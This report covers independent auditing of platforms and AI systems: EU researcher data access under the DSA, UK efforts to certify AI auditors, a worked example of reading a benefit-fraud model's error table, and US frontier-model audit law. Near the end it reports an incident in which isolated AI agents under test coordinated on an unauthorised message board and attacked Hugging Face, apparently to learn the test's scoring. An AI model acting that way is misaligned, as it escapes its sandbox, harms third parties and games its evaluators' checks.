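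The regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a request or explain why it won't, though it can take longer if it gives reasons. A researcher who applied on the first day could therefore have expected an answer in late February 2026. Once the platform receives a request, it has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. It must also suggest an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide.

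Vetted researchers can request far more data than outsiders could previously collect. The European Commission's examples include what individual users saw, the data behind their recommendations, changes to moderation systems, and the results of experiments in which a platform shows different versions of a feature to different users. Twitter's staff used such an experiment to study how its ranking affected politicians' reach. A vetted researcher can now request results like these from any very large platform, but only for experiments the platform has chosen to run.

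Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, which should help researchers who don't know what to ask for. The catalogues needn't be complete, and researchers can request data that aren't listed. Requesting unlisted data is easier for someone who understands how platforms store information. A lawyer or child psychologist might identify an important risk but still need an engineer to work out which records to request.

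Strict limits on sharing data make vetted researchers' results harder to check. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) states that these researchers can't give the data to colleagues outside the application or to the reviewers of their work. Another team would have to apply separately to repeat an analysis, and may have to wait months for the data. By contrast, ProPublica's critics could correct its work on COMPAS because they had the data.

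### Campaign groups and journalists

To get non-public data, applicants must belong to a research organisation. Coimisiún na Meán says this can include a civil society organisation that conducts scientific research mainly to support its public-interest mission. A campaign group with its own researchers might therefore qualify, but one that only lobbies or gives legal advice probably wouldn't.

The rules have no special category for journalists. A reporter could work with a university team, but everyone who handles the data must meet the conditions. Newsrooms may also find the timetable and the restrictions on use impractical, since a reporter often discovers the real story halfway through an investigation and would then need a new application.

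Researchers without a suitable affiliation can ask for public data, such as posts and how often people share them. They must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and show that they need the data. A non-profit newsroom might meet these conditions more easily than a newspaper that competes with platforms for advertising.

This route is less secure because the researcher deals directly with the platform, and a national regulator can't make the request for them. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), from the Commission's research service, says that the Commission won't give an opinion on an individual refusal but uses complaints to look for systematic breaches. Those checks may eventually improve access for everyone, but they don't help a researcher who needs data before an election next month.

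### Privacy, trade secrets and partisan research

Data access can harm the people it is meant to protect. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy used data from millions of Facebook users who had not given informed consent. An academic's app had collected the data, so a university post does not guarantee good conduct.

The vetting rules are meant to prevent this from happening again. Applicants must explain their legal basis for using personal data, identify the risks and describe their safeguards. Regulators can consult data-protection authorities. They can also require researchers to work in a secure computing environment, where they can analyse the data but not remove it. If researchers stop meeting the conditions, the regulator can end their access after giving them a chance to respond.

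Trade secrets are a legitimate concern too, because a competitor or spammer could exploit the details of a ranking system. But a company could call almost anything interesting a trade secret, so under the European Commission's rules, commercial considerations should not lead to automatic refusal. They may justify a more secure form of access. Platforms can ask for mediation, but the regulator makes the final decision.

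The rules deal less directly with political bias. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, not just disclose them, but the law doesn't require them to be politically neutral. That seems sensible, since a regulator that judged researchers' politics would be more dangerous than a partisan study. The requirements to disclose funding and publish results help readers judge possible bias. But the restrictions on sharing data make it harder for opponents to show that a study is wrong.

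### The case for including civil society

*Addressing the regulatory gap* argues that journalists and campaign groups should have a recognised place in the audit system. Hired auditors mainly check compliance, whereas independent outsiders look for harms that the standards may miss. A company can learn to satisfy a fixed standard without behaving better, or choose the fairness measure that makes its product look best. Civil society groups also have experience assessing effects on human rights and more often work with the people affected.

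The paper's example from finance is Wirecard, a German payments company whose fraud continued through several audits until journalists exposed it. The case is a good reason to have reporters as well as auditors, but it is weaker evidence for a right to data, since the reporters relied largely on whistleblowers and leaked documents. The paper also notes that outsiders have achieved results with very limited access. After the Gender Shades study of facial recognition, several companies' products became more accurate for black women. But outsiders can run such tests only if they can use the product, and nobody outside a welfare office can send test cases to its fraud model.

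The paper finds the larger gap in the EU's AI Act, which covers many such systems. For most high-risk systems outside existing product-safety laws, including hiring software, the provider assesses its own system. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, the assessor can examine the training data and, if necessary, the model. The Act gives researchers, journalists and campaigners no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

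That criticism still holds, although the AI Act gives some outsiders more power than the paper suggests. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data-protection authorities, obtain the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems. If the documents don't show whether a system has violated rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally, to organise technical tests. An equality body staffed entirely by lawyers could therefore get a system tested. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models.

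Campaign groups don't have these powers, but they can complain to the market surveillance authority, as anyone can, or try to persuade an equality body to investigate. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so much of the documentation that these bodies could request doesn't have to exist yet. The paper's complaint about the DSA is less convincing now that regulators read "research organisation" to include some campaign groups, though journalists have gained less.

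### What happened to outsiders who published

A right to data doesn't stop a company or a government from retaliating. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, had no such right when it began studying Instagram in 2020. Volunteers installed a browser add-on that recorded which posts Instagram showed them. In 2021 Facebook told the group the project broke its terms of service. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action and ended the project because it could not afford to fight such a large company in court. Facebook said the add-on also collected data on people who had not agreed to take part, and denied that it had intended to sue. *Addressing the regulatory gap* says Facebook did sue, but the dispute never reached a court.

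X went further in July 2023, when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the group had collected posts automatically in breach of X's terms, improperly used another organisation's login to a social-media analysis tool, and used selective data to drive away advertisers. The group said X was trying to silence its critics. In March 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the case, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

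On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to public data. The Commission found that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting these data automatically, and that its application process created unnecessary obstacles. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026, and American officials described the fine as an attack on American companies and free speech.

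If the courts uphold the decision, a very large platform will find it harder to use its terms of service against researchers who meet the DSA's conditions. The decision might not have saved AlgorithmWatch's project, because the volunteers recorded their personal Instagram feeds, and the right to public data may not cover what a platform shows to one logged-in user.

Later that December, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA. The other four led campaign groups: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of pressuring American platforms to censor American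 opinions. The campaigners replied that the government was punishing them for lawful criticism, and the Commission defended Europe's right to regulate companies that operate there. Ahmed, a permanent resident of the United States, went to court, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

The American government objects to more than these groups' research. Some of them also urge advertisers to avoid certain websites or ask platforms to remove posts, and a person can reasonably oppose that work without objecting to their data. But a visa ban doesn't correct a mistaken report. It also affects people who only publish research, since a researcher with family or colleagues in the United States may decide that studying an American platform isn't worth the risk.

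### Safe harbours and shared reporting

One of several protections researchers have proposed for outsiders is a legal safe harbour, a promise, by contract or by law, that a company won't sue people who test its system in good faith and follow agreed rules. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called on AI developers to offer one and to promise not to close such testers' accounts. Many developers' terms forbid probing for faults, so a tester can lose access halfway through a study. They also suggested that independent bodies, such as universities, could decide who qualifies, because a company might otherwise protect only friendly researchers.

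A safe harbour would have helped against Facebook's complaint to AlgorithmWatch and some of X's claims, which concerned how the groups had collected data. Defining good faith is the difficult part. Facebook's concern about people who had not consented was at least partly reasonable, so a safe harbour needs privacy rules. If those rules are as demanding as the DSA's, small groups may struggle to meet them.

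In 2025, Longpre and a larger group of researchers also proposed shared channels for reporting flaws. People would describe a problem on a standard form, developers would accept reports from anyone, and a central body would pass each report to every company that might be affected. Several products often use the same AI model, so a flaw in one may exist in others. Security researchers have long used similar arrangements for software bugs.

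A standard form would help people without engineering skills to report faults in enough detail. It works less well for harms that no single example reveals. For example, a parent can report an unsuitable advertisement but can't tell from one child's account whether the platform profiles children in general. A shared reporting channel also doesn't oblige a company to fix anything.

Better access, safer testing and easier reporting solve different problems, but none of them fixes the audits that platforms pay for. Solarova and colleagues mention more radical options for these audits, such as publicly funded audit bodies, which would end a platform's power to replace an auditor it dislikes. Holznagel wants auditors to stop skipping duties that are under investigation, which the Commission could address by clarifying the existing rules. Protection from governments is harder to arrange, because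 a company's safe harbour binds only that company and the DSA can't secure a European campaigner's entry to the United States.

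## Britain's attempt to make AI auditing a profession

The Digital Services Act requires auditors to have proven technical competence but doesn't specify a qualification that would prove it. Britain hopes to create such a qualification. No general British law makes companies commission AI audits, so the plan relies on customers, insurers and investors preferring auditors with recognised skills. The people carrying out the plan therefore have to decide what an AI auditor needs to know and how much of that is technical.

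### The roadmap and the consortium

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explains how the government wants to improve the outside firms that examine AI systems, including those hired by the company they examine. It reports 524 such firms in the British market, with about 12,500 employees, but their customers have little way to tell good work from bad. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but the government found their quality hard to judge, and UKAS, the national accreditation body, had accredited none of the issuers.

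The government chose to start with people rather than certify their methods or accredit the firms they work for. Certifying a method, such as a test for bias, could be slow and too expensive for small firms, and might suggest that experts agree on best practice when they don't. Accrediting firms would require general standards, but firms in this market sell very different services. Certifying people has much the same problem, so the government postponed that too. It first wanted a consortium to write a code of ethics and a skills framework. Certification would come later, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is relatively mature.

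The consortium, led by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial term of one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in that year: the skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics, a process for registering people who follow the code, and a list of the information auditors need from clients. The consortium will also consider whether the profession should eventually use certification, which usually means training and an exam, or registration, in which a professional body checks someone's existing skills and experience against its standards.

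When the roadmap came out, BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* said the consortium would bring together professional bodies, civil society and industry. Most of the founding members are standards, measurement or professional bodies, along with two independent experts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, comes closest to representing civil society. The list includes no campaign group, trade union or organisation of benefit claimants, though BCS doesn't name the consortium's observers. Companies have their own advisory group, led by the trade association techUK, but BCS describes no equivalent for people affected by AI systems.

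The government has economic reasons for wanting a profession, but its forecasts are uncertain. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* cites an official estimate that the market could grow more than eighteenfold, from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035. In the same announcement, a techUK director expects it to grow sixfold over the next decade.

Progress has been slow. techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for a conference in September 2026, reports that work on the code and the framework is under way, but that the field still has no agreed competency framework, clear career paths or professional body. In November, Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) urged the government to support "flexible certification pathways", so there does not yet seem to be a British certificate or register that an AI auditor could apply for. The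 government website now labels the roadmap as published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, and a later government could give the plan less priority.

### What practising auditors say they need to know

The fullest evidence about skills comes from *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology. It draws on interviews with 15 people who worked on AI assurance, model evaluation, technical standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance requires technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience of risk management.

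Many of them used "technical knowledge" to mean a solid foundation in data science and statistics, so that an auditor can test a system rigorously and interpret the results. Legal knowledge included the rules of a particular country and industry. Risk management means identifying what could go wrong for an organisation and reducing the danger. It also teaches professional boundaries, such as the difference between helping a client prepare for an audit and conducting the audit.

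But interviewees disagreed about how much of each kind of knowledge an auditor needs and how to apply it. They even disagreed about the word "audit". Several people with experience in fields such as finance wanted to reserve it for work with defined standards and consequences, while others used it as shorthand with clients. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen found no coherent set of activities that everyone would call AI assurance. This makes it hard to design an exam, because examiners need to know what job they are testing people for.

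Interviewees doubted that one person could have deep expertise in all three areas, and they preferred teams of specialists to generalists who knew a little of everything. A team often can't tell at the start which expertise it will need. One auditor said that people can't code for a world they don't understand. For instance, a sociologist who understands how bias arises in housing markets may be the best person to define a fairness test for software that allocates homes.

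Small audit firms may not be able to afford such a team. British regulators reduce the problem by sharing what they know through the DRCF, a forum of four regulators, which runs a group where their technical experts learn from one another about auditing AI. A small firm could also hire a lawyer or a social scientist for a single audit, although a temporary member may join after the others have settled the questions.

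*Going pro?* also treats translation between disciplines as a necessary skill. An engineer may struggle to turn a legal doctrine into a measurement, and a lawyer who can explain the doctrine may not know which details the engineer needs. The engineer may then have the same difficulty explaining the results to the lawyer. A mixed team whose members cannot explain their work to one another may produce several separate reports rather than a joint one.

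All the interviewees had a professional connection to assurance, evaluation or standards. The study did not set out to interview journalists or people affected by AI systems. A reporter might have put more emphasis on getting documents from a reluctant organisation, and a benefit claimant on knowing how appeals work in practice. The three areas of knowledge therefore describe well what the profession values, but probably leave out some of the knowledge needed for an audit.

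### How much technical knowledge is enough

The UK government's research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reached similar conclusions. According to the government's summary, all auditors need to understand risks, legal and ethical compliance, and the industry they are examining, and be able to judge a system's wider effects on society. People who audit governance, meaning how an organisation manages its AI, need more leadership and strategic skills, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge.

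Speakers at an accountants' conference suggested different minimum skills for AI assurance. ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025) reports that Dan Howl of BCS mentioned a basic grasp of statistics and Bayesian probability, so that people understand what a model can and can't do. Gareth James, a partner at the accounting firm EY, wanted anyone who assures an AI system to have used such systems and helped build them. Many lawyers, caseworkers and campaigners could meet Howl's standard after a short course, but few could meet James's.

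SFIA, an international framework of digital skills, distinguishes the skills people use in their own job from the "adjacent literacy" they need to work with others. A governance specialist needs to understand how AI systems work and what risks arise at each stage, but does not need to be able to build them. Under SFIA, auditors need more than this, because they must be able to question technical work in depth. *Building trust in AI*, from CIPFA, the British professional body for public-sector accountants, divides skills in a similar way within audit departments. Every internal auditor should understand ideas such as bias, explainability and privacy, while the team as a whole needs deeper skills, such as detecting bias in an algorithm.

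A non-technical reviewer therefore needs enough technical knowledge to ask for the right evidence and notice a poor answer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026), provides materials that could help: interview questions for each group involved with a system, a table of good practices for judging the system and its development, and a report template. The researchers tried the materials on a company's document-tagging software and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and also asked experts for their opinions. The results were encouraging, but the researchers ran both trials themselves, so it is less certain how well other people could use the materials.

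These sources and the earlier cases suggest seven practical skills:

| Skill | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the harm | Say who could lose what if the system is wrong, before anyone chooses a test | *Going pro?*, on expertise in housing |
| Reading an error table | Work out how many flags are wrong and how many cases the system misses | Howl, quoted by ICAEW, on basic statistics |
| Sampling case files | Check a random selection of decisions against the full records | Amsterdam's pilot, in which investigators re-examined flagged applications |
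| Interviewing | Ask builders, users and affected people about the same system and compare their answers | Kim and colleagues' interview questions |
| Applying a legal test | Turn a legal duty into something an engineer can measure, then judge the result | *Going pro?*, on translating legal requirements |
| Spotting what nobody measured | Compare the list of possible harms with the results in the report | Amsterdam's failure to check parents; New York's omission of age and disability |
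| Writing a finding | State the fault, the evidence and the change needed so that somebody can act | Kim and colleagues' template; the practitioners interviewed by Park and colleagues |

In the experiments, ordinary users noticed possible harms fairly easily but needed help choosing measures. Training for non-technical reviewers should therefore probably spend more time on numbers and sampling than on recognising harm.

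### Reading an error table

Suppose that a council receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are wrong. A supplier offers a model that flags 500 claims for investigation, and 100 of those flags are right. The supplier advertises the model as 95% accurate. A reviewer can check what this means by arranging the numbers in a table:

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
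| Flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,400 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 claims correctly, flagging 100 wrong claims and leaving 9,400 correct ones alone, so the supplier's figure is true. But 400 of its 500 flags are mistaken, and it misses half of the wrong claims. A model that flagged nothing would be useless, yet it would be 98% accurate because 9,800 of the claims are correct.

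Accuracy is misleading here because nearly all the claims are correct, so most of a model's score comes from not flagging correct claims. It also gives all the model's mistakes equal weight, though a missed error may cost the council money and a mistaken flag may put someone who did nothing wrong through a stressful investigation.

The model still finds ten times as many wrong claims as random selection would. If the council picked 500 claims at random, it would expect only 10 to be wrong. A reviewer who reported only that 80% of the flags are mistaken would be as selective as the supplier. A fair comparison would also include the council's existing process, as Amsterdam's did.

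Howl's recommendation of Bayesian probability is useful when a supplier has tested the model on unusual data. Bayes' rule shows how the share of flags that are right depends on how common wrong claims are:

share of flags that are right = (catch rate × share of claims that are wrong) ÷ (catch rate × share of claims that are wrong + false positive rate × share of claims that are correct)

The catch rate is the share of wrong claims that the model flags, which is 50% in this example. The false positive rate is 400 ÷ 9,800, or about 4.1%. With 2% of claims wrong, the formula gives 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04), or 20%.

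Now suppose the supplier tested the same model on old cases of which half were wrong, roughly the proportion in Rotterdam's training data. With the same catch rate and false positive rate, about 92% of the flags would be right. The supplier could honestly report that figure, but four in five flags would still be mistaken when the council used the model on ordinary claims. A reviewer can avoid being misled without deriving the formula, by asking what share of the test cases were wrong and whether the share is similar among the council's own claims.

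### Checking the files

An error table is only as accurate as the judgements about which claims were "wrong". That label may cover both deliberate fraud and misunderstood forms, as it did in Rotterdam. An experienced caseworker can read the files and tell the two apart more easily than an engineer who sees only the labels.

The files should be selected at random, because a supplier or manager who chooses them may choose flattering ones. The selection should also include files the model did not flag. If reviewers read 50 of the 500 flagged files, they can expect about 10 correct flags and 40 mistaken ones, which is enough to reveal a problem. But the other 9,500 files contain only 100 wrong claims. If reviewers read 50 of those files, there is about a 59% chance that they will find no wrong claims and wrongly conclude that the model misses nothing. If they read 200, the chance falls to about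 12%.

A non-technical reviewer can read the files but may need a statistician to decide how many to read. Rare errors and small groups of claimants require larger samples. Reviewers should also be open about their disagreements over difficult files, because two caseworkers who reach different conclusions may have found an unclear rule rather than a fault in the model.

Interviews can explain what is missing from the files. A manager may say that staff check every flag carefully, while a caseworker says there is only time to confirm it, and a claimant describes a letter written as if they were already guilty. These accounts can differ without anyone lying. A reviewer can ask all three about the same stage of the process to find the differences, then look for dates, letters or computer logs that show what usually happens.

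### From a legal test to a useful finding

Legal knowledge also affects which numbers an engineer should calculate. Under Britain's Equality Act, a rule that applies to everyone can still be unlawful if it puts disabled people, for example, at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't show the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. An engineer can't program that test directly, so a lawyer has to explain which people to compare and what counts as a disadvantage.

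One reasonable check of the council's model would compare disabled claimants with other claimants, looking only at correct claims. Suppose that disabled people made 1,000 of the 9,800 correct claims and that the model flagged 80 of those 1,000, or 8%. It would then have flagged 320 of the other 8,800, or 3.6%. Disabled people with correct claims would be more than twice as likely as others to face a needless investigation.

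The council might still argue that preventing overpayments is a legitimate aim. The lawyer would then ask whether the council could achieve that aim with less harm, perhaps by removing one variable from the model or checking the claim without contacting the claimant. The engineer could test how many wrong claims the changed model would miss. The interviewees in *Going pro?* seem to have had this kind of exchange in mind when they called for translation.

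The council also needs a finding it can act on. "The model may disadvantage disabled people" is easy to accept and then ignore. A better finding would give the two rates, the dates of the claims and the method of comparison, and name the variable that appears to cause the gap. It would ask a particular official to suspend use of that variable, repeat the test by a set date and publish the result. If the reviewers could not establish the cause, they should say so and recommend an investigation.

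Reviewers should also report what they couldn't judge. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* recommends that auditors who lack some necessary expertise explain how this limits their conclusions. For example, a team without a disability specialist could still report the gap in flags, but shouldn't claim to have examined every barrier that disabled claimants face.

### What standards and certificates test

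The standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to organisations that certify companies against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. That standard describes how a company should manage its AI through policies, assigned responsibilities and risk assessments. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifying management systems, and sets competence requirements for the people who do the audits and decide whether to grant a certificate.

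UKAS is developing accreditation for the organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS would check the certifier, and the certifier would check how a company manages its AI. Competent auditors at each stage make the certificate more credible, but it covers how the company manages its AI and doesn't show that any particular model is accurate or fair. The council's supplier could hold such a certificate and still sell the same model, which is wrong in four of every five cases it flags.

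Several people interviewed for *Going pro?* were sceptical about ISO/IEC 42001 because it often tests whether a process exists, not how well it works. One auditor said that a company could satisfy some criteria with either a tiny or an enormous amount of effort, and that a criterion wasn't much use "if I could build a Walmart between the two". Auditing against the standard takes skill, but that skill won't make up for weak criteria.

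Certificates for individuals are easier for non-engineers to obtain. The IAPP's AI Governance Professional certificate requires a multiple-choice exam on how AI works, which laws and standards apply to it, and how to manage its development and use. Candidates don't need to know how to program or to have done an audit, so lawyers and policy staff can take it. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, offers its Advanced in AI Audit certificate to people who already have a recognised audit qualification. An accountant could qualify for it, but most campaigners and caseworkers could not. The exam covers AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit techniques.

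| | ISO/IEC 42006 | AI Governance Professional | Advanced in AI Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Organisations that certify companies' AI management | Individuals | Individuals |
| Entry | Organisations must meet the standard's requirements | No earlier qualification | A recognised audit qualification |
| What it checks | Competence and procedures for auditing management systems | Knowledge of AI, law and governance | Knowledge of AI risk, operations and audit methods |

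Neither exam includes an audit of a real system, so a pass shows that candidates know the material but not that they would find more faults than someone without the certificate. *Going pro?* can't show whether they would, because it collected opinions instead of comparing people's audits. Researchers could test this directly by giving certified and uncertified reviewers the same error tables and case files and comparing which problems they find.

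Nearly all the interviewees thought certification or accreditation would benefit the field, but one said that some certificates "just look nice" and that it was hard to know which ones implied any capability. Others pointed out that experienced auditors may not bother to get certified. If mostly newcomers held certificates, having one could become a sign of inexperience.

Certificates can also become outdated. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which can act with some independence, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. A general certificate could even be dangerous if its holder felt confident enough to approve a medical or financial system without knowing that field. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen therefore recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. Britain already has a precedent in cybersecurity, where the professional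 council assesses people against a common standard and also recognises specialisms.

### The argument over compulsory certification

In a strict version of the profession, only qualified people could call themselves AI auditors or do certain audits. BCS has moved furthest in this direction. One of its reports on AI ethics says that people in AI roles with a high impact on others' lives should have to be chartered or professionally registered. BCS would also require registration for all public-sector technology jobs, including contractors' jobs.

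In a speech reported by O'Sullivan (2026) in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*, Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, compared AI assurance with medicine and law. Society requires doctors to train for years because bad medical judgement can ruin lives. She said that four out of five BCS members wanted recognised ethics training or certification. In another BCS survey, summarised by the Engineering Council, 75% of respondents said they would trust an IT professional more if that person was on a public register and accountable to a code of conduct. BCS has an interest in these findings because it already offers qualifications and professional registration.

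The comparison with medicine is partly persuasive, because a council that buys an audit often can't judge its quality, just as patients can't easily judge a diagnosis. Without some check, anyone can sell an audit, and New York's law on hiring software allows anyone independent to do so. But medical schools broadly agree on what a doctor must know, while AI auditors still disagree about what an audit is, so an exam introduced too early could give official backing to one group's definition. Caution is also sensible because many interviewees in *Going pro?* thought their own organisation was the best one to issue certificates.

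Campaigners and affected people would lose most from a compulsory scheme. Exams cost money and take time to study for, and they tend to test what existing professionals consider important. ProPublica's reporters examined COMPAS using public records, without needing permission from a professional body, and Amsterdam's Participation Council relied on its members' experience of the benefits system. According to the British roadmap, diversity is particularly important in assurance because auditors have to challenge the assumptions built into AI systems.

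A voluntary scheme could indirectly exclude these critics, though it would not silence them. techUK reports that investors want assurance evidence before they invest, insurers consider it when deciding on coverage, and buyers increasingly make AI governance a condition of contracts. If a council required registered auditors, an unregistered disability group could not bid to do the audit, even if disabled people were the ones at risk. A supplier might also use the group's lack of registration as an excuse to ignore its evidence.

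Defenders of certification can reply that campaigners could contribute without being auditors, by joining a registered auditor's team or sending it evidence. This is a reasonable answer if the campaigners are paid and can influence the scope of the audit, but less so if they are consulted only once, after the auditor has chosen the tests. It also doesn't help campaigners who want to investigate a system whose owner would never hire them.

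Credentials don't guarantee a thorough audit either, as the accounting firms' first reports under the Digital Services Act showed. But a register, unlike an exam, could hold people responsible after they qualify. In *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, recommends public lists of members, regular checks of competence, and procedures for complaints and whistleblowing. The professional body would publish disciplinary decisions and could remove members. Auditors would also have to carry insurance against claims over their professional work, once suitable policies exist. These measures would help a client who had bought a careless audit, though they might be too expensive for a small charity.

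The case for compulsory registration is therefore strongest for people who sell audits that a buyer or regulator will rely on. It is much weaker for people who examine a system independently and publish what they find, because readers can judge their evidence and the system's owner can respond to it. A council could require a registered auditor to sign the formal opinion and still pay an unregistered claimants' group to help choose the questions and review the case files.

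Some existing proposals would make such an arrangement easier. An earlier paper by techUK suggests certification that recognises several routes to expertise, so years of casework or campaigning could count towards it. Partnership on AI asks funders to support independent assurance by non-profit organisations. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation describe its auditors, including their expertise, formal credentials and relevant social background. Readers could then see, for example, that a team included statisticians but nobody who had claimed a benefit. Claimants might not want to publish personal details, but an audit report could describe their experience without naming them.

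Even in a well-designed profession, auditors would rely on the companies they examine for information. Depending on the audit, they may need anything from a few documents to the training data and the model itself. Companies often refuse because of commercial confidentiality, and a British company can currently withhold most of this information even from a fully qualified auditor. The consortium is mapping what auditors need to inform future guidelines, and the UK government says it will explore ways to put these into practice.

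## Audits of frontier AI models in the United States in 2026

Unlike Britain, Illinois will give auditors of the largest AI developers a legal right to the evidence they need, starting in 2028. Six companies have also told the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. These auditors will examine developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The case for leaving audits to specialists is strongest for these models, because few people know how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a company can't safely publish the details for others to check.

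### What outsiders learned about the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack (METR, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

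Nobody could have established this from public information. METR needed records of what the agents had done and written, and people who could work out from them which agents had cooperated and why. It published its findings the month after the attack. The count of agents is probably more reliable than the motive, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect why it acted.

METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. If it also took no payment here, OpenAI had no fee to withhold, but METR still depended on OpenAI for the records.

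*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) summarises a New York Times report based on OpenAI's internal emails. According to that report, the company had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack, and executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. Lawyers also filed a class action accusing OpenAI of breaking a computer-fraud law. Investigators needed the emails to learn that managers had ignored a warning, and the agents' records to learn how hundreds of agents coordinated.

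### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois will require an audit every year, even if nothing has gone wrong, while METR investigated after a problem had occurred. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, that California and New York already impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but Illinois is the first state to add a yearly independent audit.

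The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because companies can build more capable models with less computing as training methods improve. One of the world's best models could therefore fall below the computing threshold.

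From January 2028, each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft, and responds to serious incidents. For a risk to count as catastrophic, a single incident must be able to cause deaths, injuries or damage above the same thresholds as in California's SB 53. The incident must also involve one of the following:

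- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met related duties, such as publishing a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The audit therefore mainly shows whether a company kept its own promises. The developer chooses the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, so a company with lax thresholds could still get a clean report. The Act doesn't expressly require the auditor to test a model. The audit also doesn't cover the duty to report serious incidents, which is in another part of the Act.

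An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in engineers. The Act requires no licence and doesn't mention expertise in law or public health, or experience of using the systems. Auditors can include people with such knowledge, and their reports must list everyone who took part, so readers should be able to see whether such people were included.

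The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the results. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer other services. Illinois has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act's limits on such services and on how long a company can keep the same auditor. However, auditors must disclose their conflicts of interest and how they manage them.

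Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require them to read it on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable for details that a terrorist could use, but they would make it harder for auditors to recheck a conclusion later, or to defend it if the developer objected.

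The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. The Act appears to let the developer keep its redactions even when these offices ask for access to the report, so perhaps no official will read the whole document.

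A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The public will be able to report serious incidents to the state, but officials are only required to review reports from developers.

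### The White House accord and its deadlines

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

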